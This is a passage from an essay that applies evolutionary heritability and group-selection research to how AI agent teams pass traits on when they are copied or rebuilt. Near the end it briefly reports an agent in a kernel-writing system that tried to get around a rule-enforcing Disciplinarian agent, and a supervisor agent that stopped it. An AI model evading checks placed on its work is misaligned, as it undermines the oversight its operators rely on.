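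The variances from the four-coder example show how much this matters. In the lower two rows, each member's instructions vary independently of its teammates', and engineers always copy whole teams.

| Instructions within a team | Variance from shared surroundings | Heritability for one member | Heritability for the team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Identical | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
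| Independent | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the third row, the inherited variance of the team average falls to 1/4 and the variance from luck falls to 2/4, but the surroundings still contribute 1, so heritability is 0.25/1.75, or 0.14. The last row reproduces Bourrat's equality. A team whose planner, coder and reviewer have prompts written by three different engineers is probably closer to the lower rows, and a team whose prompts all follow one house style is closer to the upper ones. An aggregate trait such as the computing bill may therefore be more or less heritable than its components, depending on how similar the members' instructions are.

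### Traits that need a particular mix

Bourrat then considers a trait that is not the sum of the members' traits. A pair scores 1 if it has one member of each type and 0 otherwise, much as two partners might make a protein that neither can make alone. An agent version would be a team of two that needs one writer and one checker, because two writers would have nobody to review their work and two checkers would have nothing to review.

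Suppose a population has equal numbers of writers and checkers, and new teams of two form at random. Each parent team supplies one member to a new team. Whether the parent team is mixed or not, that member has a 50 percent chance of being paired with the other type. Both kinds of parent therefore have mixed offspring equally often, so the parent-offspring slope is 0, even though every writer and checker copies itself perfectly.

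If writers make up 90 percent of the population, a mixed parent still has mixed offspring half the time, because its writer meets a checker 10 percent of the time and its checker meets a writer 90 percent of the time. Nearly all unmixed parents are pairs of writers, whose offspring are mixed 10 percent of the time. The few pairs of checkers raise the average for unmixed parents to 11 percent. The slope is 0.50 − 0.11 = 0.39, and with Bourrat's correction for two parents, the heritability is 0.78.

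The corrected heritability of 0.78 gives the wrong prediction in the breeder's equation. At 90:10, 18 percent of teams are mixed, so a company that breeds only from mixed teams has a selection differential of 82 points. The equation then predicts a rise of 64 points, to 82 percent. But the members of the chosen teams are half writers and half checkers, so 50 percent of teams in the next generation are mixed. This is a rise of 32 points, as the uncorrected slope predicts. Doubling the slope assumes that a second mixed parent helps as much as the first, but for this trait it doesn't help at all, because a mixed parent has mixed offspring half the time whatever the other parent is. The next round of selection brings no rise, because the two types are now equally common and heritability is 0.

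Bourrat worries most about this instability. In groups of four that need exactly two members of each type, heritability is 0 when the types are equally common, about 0.36 when the ratio is 90:10 and about 0.06 when it is 99:1. A useful new type starts out rare, so a group that happened to contain the right mix would almost never pass that mix on, however large the group's advantage.

These problems disappear if a parent supplies all the members of its offspring. Heritability is then 1 at any proportion of types, and in Bourrat's account the members behave like a single gene with a single effect. Goodnight argues that a trait that depends on interactions can then be more heritable in groups than in individuals. A partner's effect is part of the environment for an individual whose partners change, but a group whose members stay together passes that effect on. He gives the example of policing,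 such as worker bees enforcing conformity in the hive. Policing makes individuals behave alike, which pushes the heritability of individual behaviour toward 0, but differences between groups in how strictly they police can still be inherited. A reviewer that sends back every unsubmitted change might have the same effect on a team of coders.

### Offspring variance as the mark of a unit

In Bourrat's model, an additive trait has a heritability of 1 even if the groups scatter completely in every generation. He concludes that heritability alone cannot show whether a group is a unit of evolution in its own right, and proposes low variation among a parent's offspring as another sign.

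His formula adds the variation from the random choice of members a parent supplies to the variation from the random choice of outsiders. If a parent team of two writers and two checkers supplies one member to an offspring team, in a population with equal numbers of each, that member contributes a variance of 0.25 to the offspring's number of writers, and the three outsiders contribute 0.25 each. The total is 1, so offspring with one or three writers are common. The table gives the results for teams of four as members stay together more.

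| Members supplied by each parent | f | Heritability of the share of writers | Heritability of having two of each | Variance in the offspring's number of writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Keeping half of a team together makes surprisingly little difference here. The share of writers looks perfectly heritable in every row, and only the last two columns distinguish a team that reproduces from a collection of agents that once worked together.

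Bourrat defends the criterion by distinguishing two meanings of "like begets like". Offspring may match their parent on average while differing widely from one another, or each may match it closely. He counts only the second as reliable transmission. He also concedes that offspring variance cannot be the sole test, since that test would rank asexual organisms above sexual ones.

Low variance can also mislead as a guide to selection, because a population without differences has low variance too. If every agent in a company were a writer, the variance would be 0 even if the teams scattered in every generation. Bourrat notes that the criterion also needs the offspring's average to be close to the parent's, because offspring that all drift in the same direction would vary little too.

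Groups can also produce consistent offspring without passing on an exact mix of members. Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*, simulated 1,000 groups of red and blue cells, each founded by 15 cells from a single parent group. In each generation they removed the fifth of the groups furthest from an even mix. At first, offspring moved away from an even mix because of random sampling and the faster growth of red cells. After several thousand generations, the cells had evolved growth and competition rates that brought a group back to nearly equal numbers whatever mix it started with.

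Doulcier and colleagues call this heredity, but it is closer to copying fidelity. A group that corrects itself to an even mix erases the accidental differences between parents. Offspring therefore match successful parents closely, though the regression slope of offspring on parent may be low. The equivalent for an agent team would be a coordination rule that has the planner start a reviewer if the team lacks one. Teams with that rule would keep their mix even if an engineer assembled them carelessly. The heritable difference would then be whether a team has the rule.

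### Copying teams whole or drawing on a shared pool

These are models of cells and groups of cells, so applying them to agent teams is an inference. Copying a team's whole record corresponds to f = 1. Building each new team from a shared library, with every member taken from a different record, corresponds to f = 0. If an engineer keeps three members of a four-member team and takes the fourth from the library, f is 2/3 for the parent that supplied the three.

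The writer and checker example understates how well a library preserves a team's roles, because engineers do not usually draw members at random. An engineer who needs a reviewer will pick a reviewer. The fit between particular members may still be lost. Suppose that half of the coders in a library describe their changes in one format and half in another, and that each reviewer can read only one of the two. A team works only if its coder and reviewer match. Random draws within each role produce a matching team half the time, whether or not the coder came from one, so the heritability of matching is 0. If engineers copy the pair together, it is 1.

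In *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues (2015) reach a similar conclusion about groups of unlike partners. They write that the heritability of such a group's traits is limited unless the same partners stay together over generations, for example by dispersing together or by passing from parent to offspring. They observe that only symbionts that pass from parent to offspring have become part of a new, higher-level organism, as the ancestors of plastids (the structures in which plants carry out photosynthesis) did.

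Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, ran an experiment that comes close to comparing the two ways of copying. They made two kinds of yeast from one ancestor. In one, the cells stay attached after dividing, so each cluster is a single lineage. In the other, free cells clump together with whatever cells are nearby. For 24 weeks they grew 20 populations of each kind, and after each day of growth they kept only the cells that sank to the bottom of a tube within five minutes, which favours large groups.

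They then competed the evolved yeast against its ancestor. Yeast that stayed together had gained a 28 percent advantage in the sinking phase. Yeast that clumped had gained 3 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and had improved mainly by growing faster. Yet the clumping yeast, grown alone, sank 12 times as fast as its ancestor. Pentz and colleagues attribute the contrast to the mix of types within clumps. Their measure of assortment, which is 0 when groups form at random and 1 when each group contains a single type, averaged 0.06 for the clumping yeast and was 1 for the yeast that stayed together. In a mixed clump, unimproved cells sink along with improved ones, so selection among clumps hardly changes how common each type is. The experiment measured fitness, not heritability, but it supports Bourrat's conclusion that groups respond better to selection when their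 members stay together.

Selection among groups can still have an effect when new groups draw their members from a shared pool. *Holobiont Evolution* (Roughgarden, 2020) models animals together with the microbes that live in them. In one version the young receive their parents' microbes (lineal inheritance), and in the other they draw from a pool to which all parents contribute (collective inheritance). Selection among hosts changed the population in both versions. The company that bred only from mixed pairs of writers and checkers also changed its pool, from 10 percent checkers to 50, which raised the share of mixed teams from 18 percent to 50. But no team passed its own mix to its successors, and for a trait that depends on the mix, the gains stopped at 50 percent.

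Copying whole teams also makes it easier to lose a good new component, because the component starts out in very few teams. Pentz and colleagues calculate the odds of losing a helpful mutation that arises at the start of the growth phase and leaves 100 copies, when groups have 50 cells and 1 percent of groups survive. If cells stay together, the copies sit in two groups, and the mutation dies out 98 percent of the time. If cells mix freely, the copies spread over about 100 groups, and it dies out 36 percent of the time. Similarly, an improved reviewer prompt that exists in only one or two teams could be lost when the company retires those teams for unrelated reasons. Engineers can recover a lost prompt more easily than yeast can recover a lost mutation, if they keep records of retired teams and test their parts.

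## What happened when biologists bred whole groups?

Laboratories have tried both ways of founding new groups, copying a group whole and drawing on a shared pool. Some bred groups of a single species, such as beetles or hens, and others bred communities of several species. In one of the first attempts to breed communities, published in 2000, Swenson, Wilson and Elias selected soils, with all the microbes in them, for how well plants grew in them. In a follow-up, Swenson and other colleagues selected communities of pond bacteria for how well they broke down the pollutant 3-chloroaniline. The selected communities did better than controls in both experiments. But Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and Mitri (2019), in *Artificially selecting microbial communities*, do not find the results entirely conclusive, because the traits fluctuated from round to round and selection did not work in every repeat.

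A community's performance can rise over repeated transfers even when nobody selects for it, so a fair test also needs lines in which the experimenter picks the parent communities at random. *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection* (Yu, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) analyzed 13 experiments, from seven publications, that had such a control and met its other criteria. On average, the selected communities finished 28 percent better than the randomly chosen ones, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 percent worse to 76 percent better, so there may be no effect. Much of the average advantage comes from a single experiment, in which communities selected for breaking down an antifungal drug scored nine times as high as their controls. Without that experiment, the average advantage is 9 percent, just short of statistical significance. In Swenson's pollutant experiment,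 one of the 13, the selected communities finished 0.2 percent ahead.

These figures describe the response to selection, not heritability. By the breeder's equation, a small response can mean that communities did not pass on the trait, or that they differed so little that choosing among them had little effect. Yu and colleagues could not extract the variation among communities from the publications, so they could not tell which explanation applied.

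### Beetles and hens

Selection has changed groups of a single species more clearly. Wade selected groups of flour beetles for large or small population size. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, after nine rounds the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. Because Wade selected in both directions, changes that affect all laboratory beetles alike cannot explain this gap. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that selection among individual beetles was not effective. Leaf area in Goodnight's cress likewise responded to selection among groups but not among individuals.

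Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop can lower the coop's total, because those hens are also the ones that peck and cannibalise the others, as *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* describes a programme, begun in 1982, in which Muir instead caged hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a unit. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Selection is the most likely cause of so large a fall, but the hens that lived alone cannot show how mortality in shared cages would have changed without it.

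Communities of microbes are harder to breed than cages of hens. Arias-Sánchez and colleagues point out that an animal's genes mostly stay in the same proportions as it grows, while the species in a flask multiply at different rates. Many microbial generations also pass between selections. The mix of species that gave a community its high score may therefore be gone by the end of the next round.

### Three ways to found a community

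The experimenter also has to decide how the chosen communities will reproduce. With microbes, one method is to start each new tube with a propagule, a small sample of a single chosen community. Another is to mix all the chosen communities into a migrant pool and fill every new tube from it. Swenson's team used a migrant pool.

Goodnight's 1990 definition, reproduced by Whitham (2003), requires interacting species to stay together for their interaction to be heritable at the community level. Propagules keep them together. *Simulating selection and evolution at the community level using common garden data* (Shuster, Keith and Whitham, 2022) describes supporting evidence from earlier experiments with pairs of flour beetle species. Selection among the pairs produced traits that were linked across the two species, and the link disappeared when researchers separated the species.

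The meta-analysis supports the same conclusion. Experiments that mixed the chosen communities did worse than those that kept them apart, and experiments with more communities in each line did better. Both results held when Yu and colleagues left out the antifungal experiment. One laboratory had tried both methods on the same trait, the total mass of microbes. When it selected for low mass, its propagule lines ended 13 percent below the controls and its migrant pool line 8 percent below. When it selected for high mass, neither method beat the controls. The comparison was small, with three propagule lines and one migrant pool line in each direction.

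Keeping lines apart preserves resemblance but doesn't create new combinations of species. Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities*, propose a third method, disassembly, to create them. The experimenter separates each chosen community into its species, stores them, and builds new communities with equal numbers of cells from each species. Most new communities have the same species as one parent, but a few gain or lose a species.

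Suppose one of the two best communities contains species A to D and the other contains E to H. Propagules of the first can contain only A to D, or fewer if a species dies out. A migrant pool combines all eight species, but every new tube then starts from the same mixture, so the tubes differ little. Disassembly might produce one tube with A, B, C and D, another with A, B and C, and a third with A, B, C, D and F.

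Vessman and colleagues compared the three methods in a computer model. Each run started with 21 communities of four species, drawn from a set of 15. Every species could break down some of ten toxins, but doing so slowed its growth. After each round, the seven communities that had broken down the most toxin became the parents of the next 21. Under disassembly, five of the new communities gained a species and five lost one. The researchers ran each method 50 times, for 50 rounds each time.

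All three methods raised the score of the median community, but only disassembly reliably raised the score of the best one, by 0.22. The best score hardly changed with propagules and fell by 0.12 with migrant pools. Vessman and colleagues also scored all 32,767 communities that the 15 species could form. In 17 of the 50 disassembly runs, the most common community at the end was the best of those 32,767.

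Almost all of this improvement came from finding good combinations of existing species. The species did evolve, mostly toward faster growth and less work on toxins, but their larger populations made up for the reduced work, and turning mutation off made no significant difference. Scores tended to be lower when more tubes received a new species in each round, probably because frequent changes broke up combinations that already worked.

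### When a worse community scores higher

A community can also score high by chance, in which case its offspring will not share the high score. In *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success*, Xie, Yuan and Shou (2019) traced this problem to the laboratory pipette. They simulated communities of two species, a Helper that digests farm waste and a Manufacturer that needs the Helper's by-product to grow. The Manufacturer diverts some of its growth to making a product that the experimenter wants. Manufacturers that divert less grow faster, so they spread within every community, and only the experimenter's choice among communities can hold them back.

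Xie and colleagues simulated 100 communities at a time, each founded with about 100 units of biomass. The best one supplied 60 to 70 of the next 100 communities, and the runner-up supplied the rest. This strong selection barely increased the amount of product. The amount a community made depended on how much growth its Manufacturers gave up to make the product, how many cells it started with, and the starting ratio of the two species. Only the first passed to offspring communities. The other two varied by chance, since a pipette meant to transfer 100 cells can easily deliver 70 or 130.

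Chance can hide a heritable difference. Suppose, as a simplification, that a community's product is its starting number of cells times the percentage of growth its Manufacturers divert. Community A starts with 85 cells and diverts 12 percent, which gives 1,020 units. Community B starts with 120 cells and diverts 10 percent, which gives 1,200. The experimenter picks B. But new communities start with 100 cells on average, so B's offspring will average 1,000 units, while A's would have averaged 1,200.

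Xie and colleagues found three remedies. Using a cell sorter, a machine that can place a set number of each species in every tube, brought the product close to its theoretical maximum. A longer growth period let communities with a poor start catch up, because those with a good start ran out of nutrients. Selecting less strictly, by having the ten best communities each found ten new ones, improved the product somewhat, because communities with good Manufacturers and a poor start had a chance to reproduce. But once the cell sorter had removed chance differences in how communities started, concentrating on the very best community worked better again.

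This luck affects the founding of the whole group, whereas the luck in the last section affected each of the four coders separately. The experimenter has to remove founding luck by founding groups more carefully.

### Raising heritability by changing the procedure

Xie and Shou (2021), in *Steering ecological-evolutionary dynamics to improve artificial selection of microbial communities*, measured the parent-offspring slope for the product in the same model. The two species returned to nearly the same ratio by the end of each round, whatever ratio they started with, so an accidental difference in the starting ratio changed a parent's product but was not passed on to its offspring. Even with the total starting biomass held constant, the slope was about zero, and the product barely improved in 1,000 rounds.

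Xie and Shou then replaced 30 percent of the biomass in every new community with Helpers from a stock that did not evolve. The slope became clearly positive, and output rose. With more Helpers, a community's output depended less on its starting ratio and more on how much its Manufacturers diverted, which is the part that offspring inherit. The two species and their mutation rates were unchanged, so the new way of starting communities had raised the heritability of the trait.

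The best recipe changed as the communities evolved. In a more complicated version of the model, Xie and Shou estimated heritability every 100 rounds under five recipes: no addition, 30 or 60 percent extra Helpers, and 30 or 60 percent extra Manufacturers. They switched whenever another recipe gave a significantly higher estimate. The product improved faster this way than with no addition, while switching to the recipe with the lowest estimate slowed improvement. Adding a fixed 30 or 60 percent of Helpers throughout gave almost no benefit. An experimenter can follow this method without knowing why one recipe works better than another, but each check requires growing and measuring many extra communities.

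These simulations model two species with known interactions, and natural communities contain far more species. But Xie and Shou cite a laboratory case in which the procedure made a similar difference. Researchers selecting marine microbes for their ability to digest chitin, the material of crab shells, made no progress until they began continually adjusting the length of each round to stop unwanted species from taking over.

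### Does measured heritability predict the response?

If heritability is useful for planning, an estimate made before selection should predict what selection achieves. Shuster and colleagues tested this with records of the insects and other arthropods on 44 cottonwood trees in a Utah test garden. The trees were copies of nine genotypes, and a census in each of three years covered 102 arthropod species. The researchers used a statistical method to give the community on each tree one score, so that trees with similar species in similar numbers had similar scores. The broad-sense heritability of these scores, based on the differences between tree genotypes, was 0.60 to 0.68.

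Shuster and colleagues then simulated selection using their recorded data. They took the ten trees with the highest scores in 2004 and the ten with the lowest, and looked up the communities on those trees in 2005. From these they took the five highest and five lowest and looked them up in 2006. The high and low groups continued to have different scores, while groups of trees picked at random did not. The realized heritability averaged 0.45 or 0.43, depending on how they calculated the selection differential.

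Shuster and colleagues conclude that community heritability predicts the response to selection. It correctly predicted the direction, but the response was about a third smaller than heritabilities of 0.60 to 0.68 would imply, although it lies near the lower end of the confidence intervals. The ratio of the response to the selection differential is also hard to interpret. They divided the selection differential by the standard deviation of the scores but did not do the same with the response, so the ratio equals a heritability only if that standard deviation is 1.

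A larger difficulty is that no community had offspring. Most of the insects live for only one year, and a new set then settles on the same tree. The test shows that a tree gathers similar insects every year, which is closer to persistence than to inheritance. A study of pinyon pines that Shuster and colleagues describe does include a new generation. Mature trees that tolerate drought have different root fungi from those that do not, and when seedlings of both kinds were grown together in one garden, they acquired the same fungi as their mothers.

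In both cases, the new community resembles the old one because the tree's inherited traits determine which of the insects and fungi that arrive from outside stay.

### Resemblance that lasts without the experimenter

In laboratory experiments, the experimenter often provides the inheritance that the tree provides in the garden. Lean, Doolittle and Bielawski argue in *Community-level evolutionary processes* that studies of community selection impose inheritance through their design, and so offer only weak support for the idea that communities evolve by selection in nature. Imposed inheritance can still be useful to a breeder who keeps imposing it.

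Vessman and colleagues tested whether the gains lasted once selection stopped. During selection by disassembly, they had started every community with ten cells of each species, marked down communities that lost a species, and put lost species back. After round 50, they took the best communities and diluted them into fresh tubes for 25 more rounds without selection. Scores fell by 0.21 on average, which cancelled nearly all of the 0.22 gain and left the communities no better than the average community at the start. Communities from the propagule and migrant pool methods lost only 0.02 to 0.03, but their best scores had never improved. An engineer who restarts every agent team from saved files makes new teams resemble old ones, much as the breeders did during disassembly.

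Other groups can come to restore their own traits, as the red and blue cells simulated by Doulcier and colleagues eventually did (see the last section). Before that, evenly mixed (purple) groups persisted only because some offspring happened to be near purple and selection removed those furthest from it. The researchers call this stochastic correction.

The researchers call the evolved groups' return to an even mix developmental correction, by analogy with an embryo that grows into a normal adult despite small disturbances. It depended on two changes in the cells. Both colours evolved to grow so fast that they crowded each other before the round ended, so the final numbers depended on competition and no longer on which colour had the better start. Blue cells also stopped hindering red ones, though red cells still hindered blue ones. Red cells therefore grew to their own limit however many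 blue cells there were, and blue cells filled the remaining space.

Doulcier and colleagues then stopped selecting for colour, as Vessman and colleagues had stopped selecting for toxin breakdown. Groups of the original cells became entirely red or entirely blue in fewer than ten generations, even when they started out purple. Groups of the evolved cells stayed close to purple for the whole simulation when there was no mutation, and for more than 200 generations when there was.

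This kind of correction preserves a good trait only if it returns the group to the composition that produces the trait. The two species in Xie and Shou's communities also returned to a fixed ratio, but that ratio kept output below its maximum. In Doulcier and colleagues' model, selection shifted the composition to which groups returned until it produced the target colour.

Selection among groups can also stop members of a group from driving each other out. In one version of the 2019 model, Helpers could evolve to grow faster than Manufacturers. When selection was ineffective, they did, and the Manufacturers nearly died out. Effective selection kept the Helpers' growth far below its limit, and both species survived. Arias-Sánchez and colleagues describe a similar laboratory result, in which selection among groups of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* bacteria favoured lineages that gave up some of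 their own reproduction for the good of the group.

The heritability of a group's trait thus depends on how the breeder founds new groups as well as on what the groups contain. Heritability can also evolve, though whether it does may depend on the procedure too. In Doulcier and colleagues' model, competition cannot correct the colour unless the cells crowd one another before the round ends. If each group starts with very few cells or has too little time to grow, the faster-growing colour takes over. A breeder who needs shorter rounds can compensate by founding each group with more cells. When they removed competition from the model, the two colours evolved equal growth rates and the average mix stopped drifting toward red. But nothing corrected the errors from sampling 15 cells at a time, so these built up over the generations, and the groups stayed purple only while selection kept removing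 those that had strayed.

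## Which traits are copied when a team is redeployed, and which must form again?

The breeders in the last section could raise or lower heritability by changing how they founded new groups. An engineer starts a new agent team from a record, so which traits the team inherits depends on what the record contains and how the new members use it.

Some research systems store their teams as ordinary files, which an engineer can copy without error. *Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Meta-Team, in which each agent has its own folder. One file holds the agent's role prompt, and another lists its base model and the tools it may use. Others hold lessons from earlier jobs, written procedures called skills, profiles of the agent's teammates and notes on working with each of them. The team also shares a list of available agents and a "constitution", a prompt with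 rules for everyone.

Behaviour is harder to copy. If the coder's prompt contains the fifty-line rule, every offspring team receives it word for word, but the team's review rate still depends on whether the coder follows the rule, how long the coder's changes are and which jobs arrive. For each part of a team, an engineer therefore needs to know whether it is in the record, whether copying keeps it word for word, what else influences its effect, and whether teams differ in it enough for selection to act.

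### How much the files can carry

Hao and colleagues tested how much a team's performance depends on its files. They started with a hand-designed team and gave it about 20 tasks from each set of test problems. After each task, the agents discussed what had gone wrong and edited their files. The researchers then froze the files and ran the team on new tasks with the same base model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across nine groups of tasks, the edited team averaged 62.7 points, compared with 56.1 for the starting team. Only the files differed between the two teams, so the gain came from the edits.

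The agents' individual prompts and skills mattered most. On repair tasks from the software project Ansible, the score rose from 40.8 to 53.9 when agents could edit everything. It reached 48.5 when they could not edit their individual prompts and skills, 50.7 when they could not edit the notes about teammates, and 51.9 when they could not edit the shared rules and the list of agents.

Even when teams inherit large gains, they may not differ enough for selection to act on. Hao and colleagues repeated the whole process three times from the same starting team. The Ansible scores of the three resulting teams had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 for repeated tests of the unedited team, which reflects measurement variation alone. The three edited teams may therefore have been equally good, and a company that bred only from the highest-scoring one would probably have gained nothing.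 Their files may still have differed in ways that affect other traits, such as the review rate.

### Role structure

A list of roles is easy to copy, but it may not determine which agents do the work. Meta-Team recruits agents from its list as each task requires. In *EvoTeam* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026), one agent acts as chairman and similarly picks members from a roster. If a company's planner calls in the reviewer only for jobs that look risky, an offspring team inherits access to a reviewer, but its review rate forms again, depending on the jobs it receives.

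The value of a role structure also depends on the kind of task. *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-aware Policy Optimization* (2026) optimised teams on maths problems, then tested them on other maths problems, questions that require several documents, and coding. A fixed team built by one method scored 8.5 points lower on average than a team the same method optimised for the new tasks. The gap was 3.5 points for another method, which keeps its set of agents but can vary how they work.

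Teams lose much less performance when they move between similar tasks. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) swapped team configurations between two sets of maths problems. Compared with a configuration optimised on the target set, the transferred configuration scored 1.17 points lower in one direction and 0.20 points higher in the other.

Cao, He and colleagues describe a team that had evolved for web research. It coordinated its searches and written answers well, but on a programming task it never set up a process for writing and testing code. In a broader test, teams that had evolved on one kind of task and then continued to evolve on another ended up behind teams that had evolved only on the second kind, even when the inherited role structure suited the new tasks.

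Teams that do the same work may not differ much in structure. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) reports that optimised designs converge on a few patterns in each field. Maths teams generate several solutions and check them, while coding teams run their code and retry after errors. If every software team in a company uses the same pattern, the heritability of that pattern is undefined, as it was when every team reviewed 70 percent of its work.

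Team designs vary more before optimisation. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) covers 28,568 working designs for 26 reasoning tasks. How the agents are connected, what information they pass along and how their prompts are structured affected performance, and these effects held in searches the researchers set aside for testing. Selection on role structure would therefore probably have the most effect early on, while engineers are still trying different designs.

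### Prompts

Teams probably differ most in their prompts, because engineers write them separately and edit them often. Even an exact copy of a prompt can work differently on another model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers optimised prompts for chess puzzles on one model at a time and then tried them on the others. The prompt optimised on a model called Jev improved the results of all seven other models. The prompt optimised on Flash Lite brought the largest gain on its own model but made five of the others worse, so a company that chose its parent prompt by that gain would have picked one that transferred badly.

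Prompts can also be specific to a task. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), prompts evolved on one small model kept much of their benefit on three other models when the task stayed the same, but they specialised in that task. The paper's four tasks differed widely, from answering multi-step questions to removing personal information from text.

*SkillAdam* (2026) reports that agents with skills optimised on GPT-5.5 kept 81.3 percent of their score when researchers moved the skills unchanged to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 76.2 percent for skills from a rival method. Such percentages are commonly reported but hard to interpret, because they combine the loss of the skills' benefit with the lower ability of the smaller model. Testing each model without skills would separate the two.

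### Tools and the services behind them

A configuration usually records a tool's name and settings, but someone else may run the service behind the tool. Meta-Team's web-search agent sends its queries to Serper, a commercial service that returns Google results, and reads the top five. A team redeployed next month with the same tool name, query and result limit can receive different pages.

Another of Hao and colleagues' test sets used imitations of an online shop, email and a calendar that ran on the researchers' own machines. An engineer can copy such services along with the team, so traits that depend on local tools should be passed on more reliably than traits that depend on outside services, although I know of no direct comparison.

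A change to a service that teams use does not necessarily reduce heritability. If a search provider starts returning better pages to everyone, the only effect may be transmission bias. Heritability falls only if the change affects some teams more than others.

Some tools are themselves language models, and a design can depend on which one it uses. *MoHA* (Chao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of models that answer questions about long videos, in which a planner decides which part of a video to examine and an observer reports what is there. The researchers adapted the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the models. A harness is close to a configuration without its choice of model. With GPT-5.5 as planner, the harness adapted to a newer observer raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over the starting harness. With an older version of the observer,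 the same harness raised accuracy by only 4.3 points.

### Protocols in code and protocols in prompts

A coordination protocol can be code that runs regardless of what the members do, or written instructions for how the members should behave. Meta-Team has both. Its code delivers each message to the recipient's mailbox and ends a job when an agent submits the final answer, while its constitution consists of written instructions.

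Hao and colleagues describe how one rule entered the constitution. Asked which book a person had read most slowly, the team answered wrongly because the search agent had passed on estimated word counts without marking them as estimates. The planner and the search agent found the mistake when they discussed the result, and the team added a rule that agents must label any value they look up with its source and their confidence in it. An engineer can copy the text of this rule to another team, but whether that team labels its values depends on how well its model follows the rule.

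Cao, He and colleagues call their interaction rules "soft coordination guidance", and their agents judge which rule suits the situation. They also show how an inherited rule can do harm. A rule from diagnostic tasks directed one agent to report its findings to the planner and then finish the job. On a task that required new code, following the same rule could end the job before any agent had written code.

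Code can enforce a step directly. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompts and skills from hooks, pieces of code that run automatically at fixed points, for example to check a tool call before it happens. A hook could block the release of any change longer than fifty lines until the reviewer had approved it. Every offspring team would then review its long changes, but the overall review rate would still vary with the share of long changes, which depends on the coder and the jobs. If the hook blocked every unreviewed change, the rate would be 100 percent in every team that had it, and selection could act only on the difference between teams with and without the hook.

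*Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that coded protocols keep their effect with new members. In the game it studies, ten simulated players combine elements to discover new ones, such as steam from water and fire, and a program decides which discoveries each player hears about. The researchers used a language model to write and improve these programs. After 150 steps, the best programs from five searches beat the best standard method by 33 percent on average.

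Colas and colleagues then ran the five programs unchanged in groups the programs had not been optimised for. The advantage was 17 percent with 6 players and 49 percent with 20. It was 18 percent when the players chose combinations at random, and 16 percent when the players were language models.

The programs nevertheless relied on what the players knew. When the researchers kept the schedule of who shared with whom but picked the shared discoveries at random, groups with the best programs found 67 elements instead of 88. Because the code responds to what the members know, it sends different messages in every deployment. The game is simple, and the experiment measured the programs' advantage over other methods, so it cannot show how similar two groups running the same program would be.

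An agent can also enforce a rule on its teammates. In *Evolving Agent Teams*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes kernels, which are programs that run on graphics chips. A supervisor agent watches each team, works out why it has stopped improving and designs the next one. The first version, a single agent, kept abandoning the chip's fast but difficult matrix instructions for simpler code. The supervisor added an agent called the Disciplinarian to block any change that did not use those instructions. The next version produced the first correct kernel that used them, although the supervisor had to stop one attempt to get around the rules.

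The supervisor later gave the team the option of starting helper agents in pairs, but the fifth version never used it. The supervisor then assigned two agents to work in parallel, one on the blocked problem and one on everything else, and the kernel's speed rose by 44 percent. An offspring team can therefore inherit an optional protocol in full and never use it.

### Shared memory as inheritance

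Evolving Agent Teams also explains in detail how memory passes from one team to the next. Cao, Mao and colleagues describe a team by its roles, its coordination and its knowledge management, or how members record and share what they learn. On one task, a kernel for running the DeepSeek-V3 language model, the supervisor tried over 100 team configurations. Every team could read a file system containing the code so far, a document of lessons learned and the reports of earlier teams.

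The fourth version's report recommended a particular way of feeding data to the chip's matrix instructions. The fifth, sixth and seventh versions ignored it because it was not in the shared document of lessons. The supervisor concluded that lost knowledge was the system's biggest structural weakness. For the eighth version, it added a Knowledge Integrator that combined the scattered findings into one plan, and it required every later team to read that plan. The eighth version got the recommended method to work in a separate test, and the ninth built it into the kernel.

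No file was lost or altered in these four rounds. The later teams could have opened the old report at any time, but nothing directed them to it. A note therefore affects an offspring team only if it reaches the new deployment and the new members read it. An engineer can ensure that they read it with a prompt that requires them to, or with code that loads the note for them.

Memory can also pass on outdated information. The ninth version changed the kernel's structure, which made all earlier analysis of what slowed the kernel down out of date, so the next version had to measure everything again. In various tasks, the supervisor invented roles to deal with this problem, including a Dead-End Revisitor that rechecks ideas earlier teams rejected and a Fresh-Eyes Agent that retries them without preconceptions.

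Cao, Mao and colleagues state that their system has "no population and no crossover". Each team replaces the one before it, so there are no contemporaries whose differences could reappear in their offspring. The system shows transmission along a single line but provides no evidence about heritability. It is also hard to tell what caused the kernel to improve, because each team inherited the kernel as well as the notes, and the same supervisor designed every team. Hao and colleagues' test separates these causes better, because their frozen team worked on new tasks and could not build on its earlier answers.

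Some kinds of memory may only be useful to the team that wrote them. Cao, He and colleagues let agents take their skills from team to team but keep interaction rules within each team. When their system and Meta-Team learned from several kinds of task at once instead of one kind at a time, Meta-Team's average fell from 58.30 to 55.55 points, while their system's rose from 58.85 to 59.58. The comparison comes from the developers of one of the systems, but it suggests that rules for working together are more specific than individual skills. Meta-Team's profiles of particular teammates should be more specific still. If an engineer replaces the coder, its notes on the old coder may mislead the reviewer.

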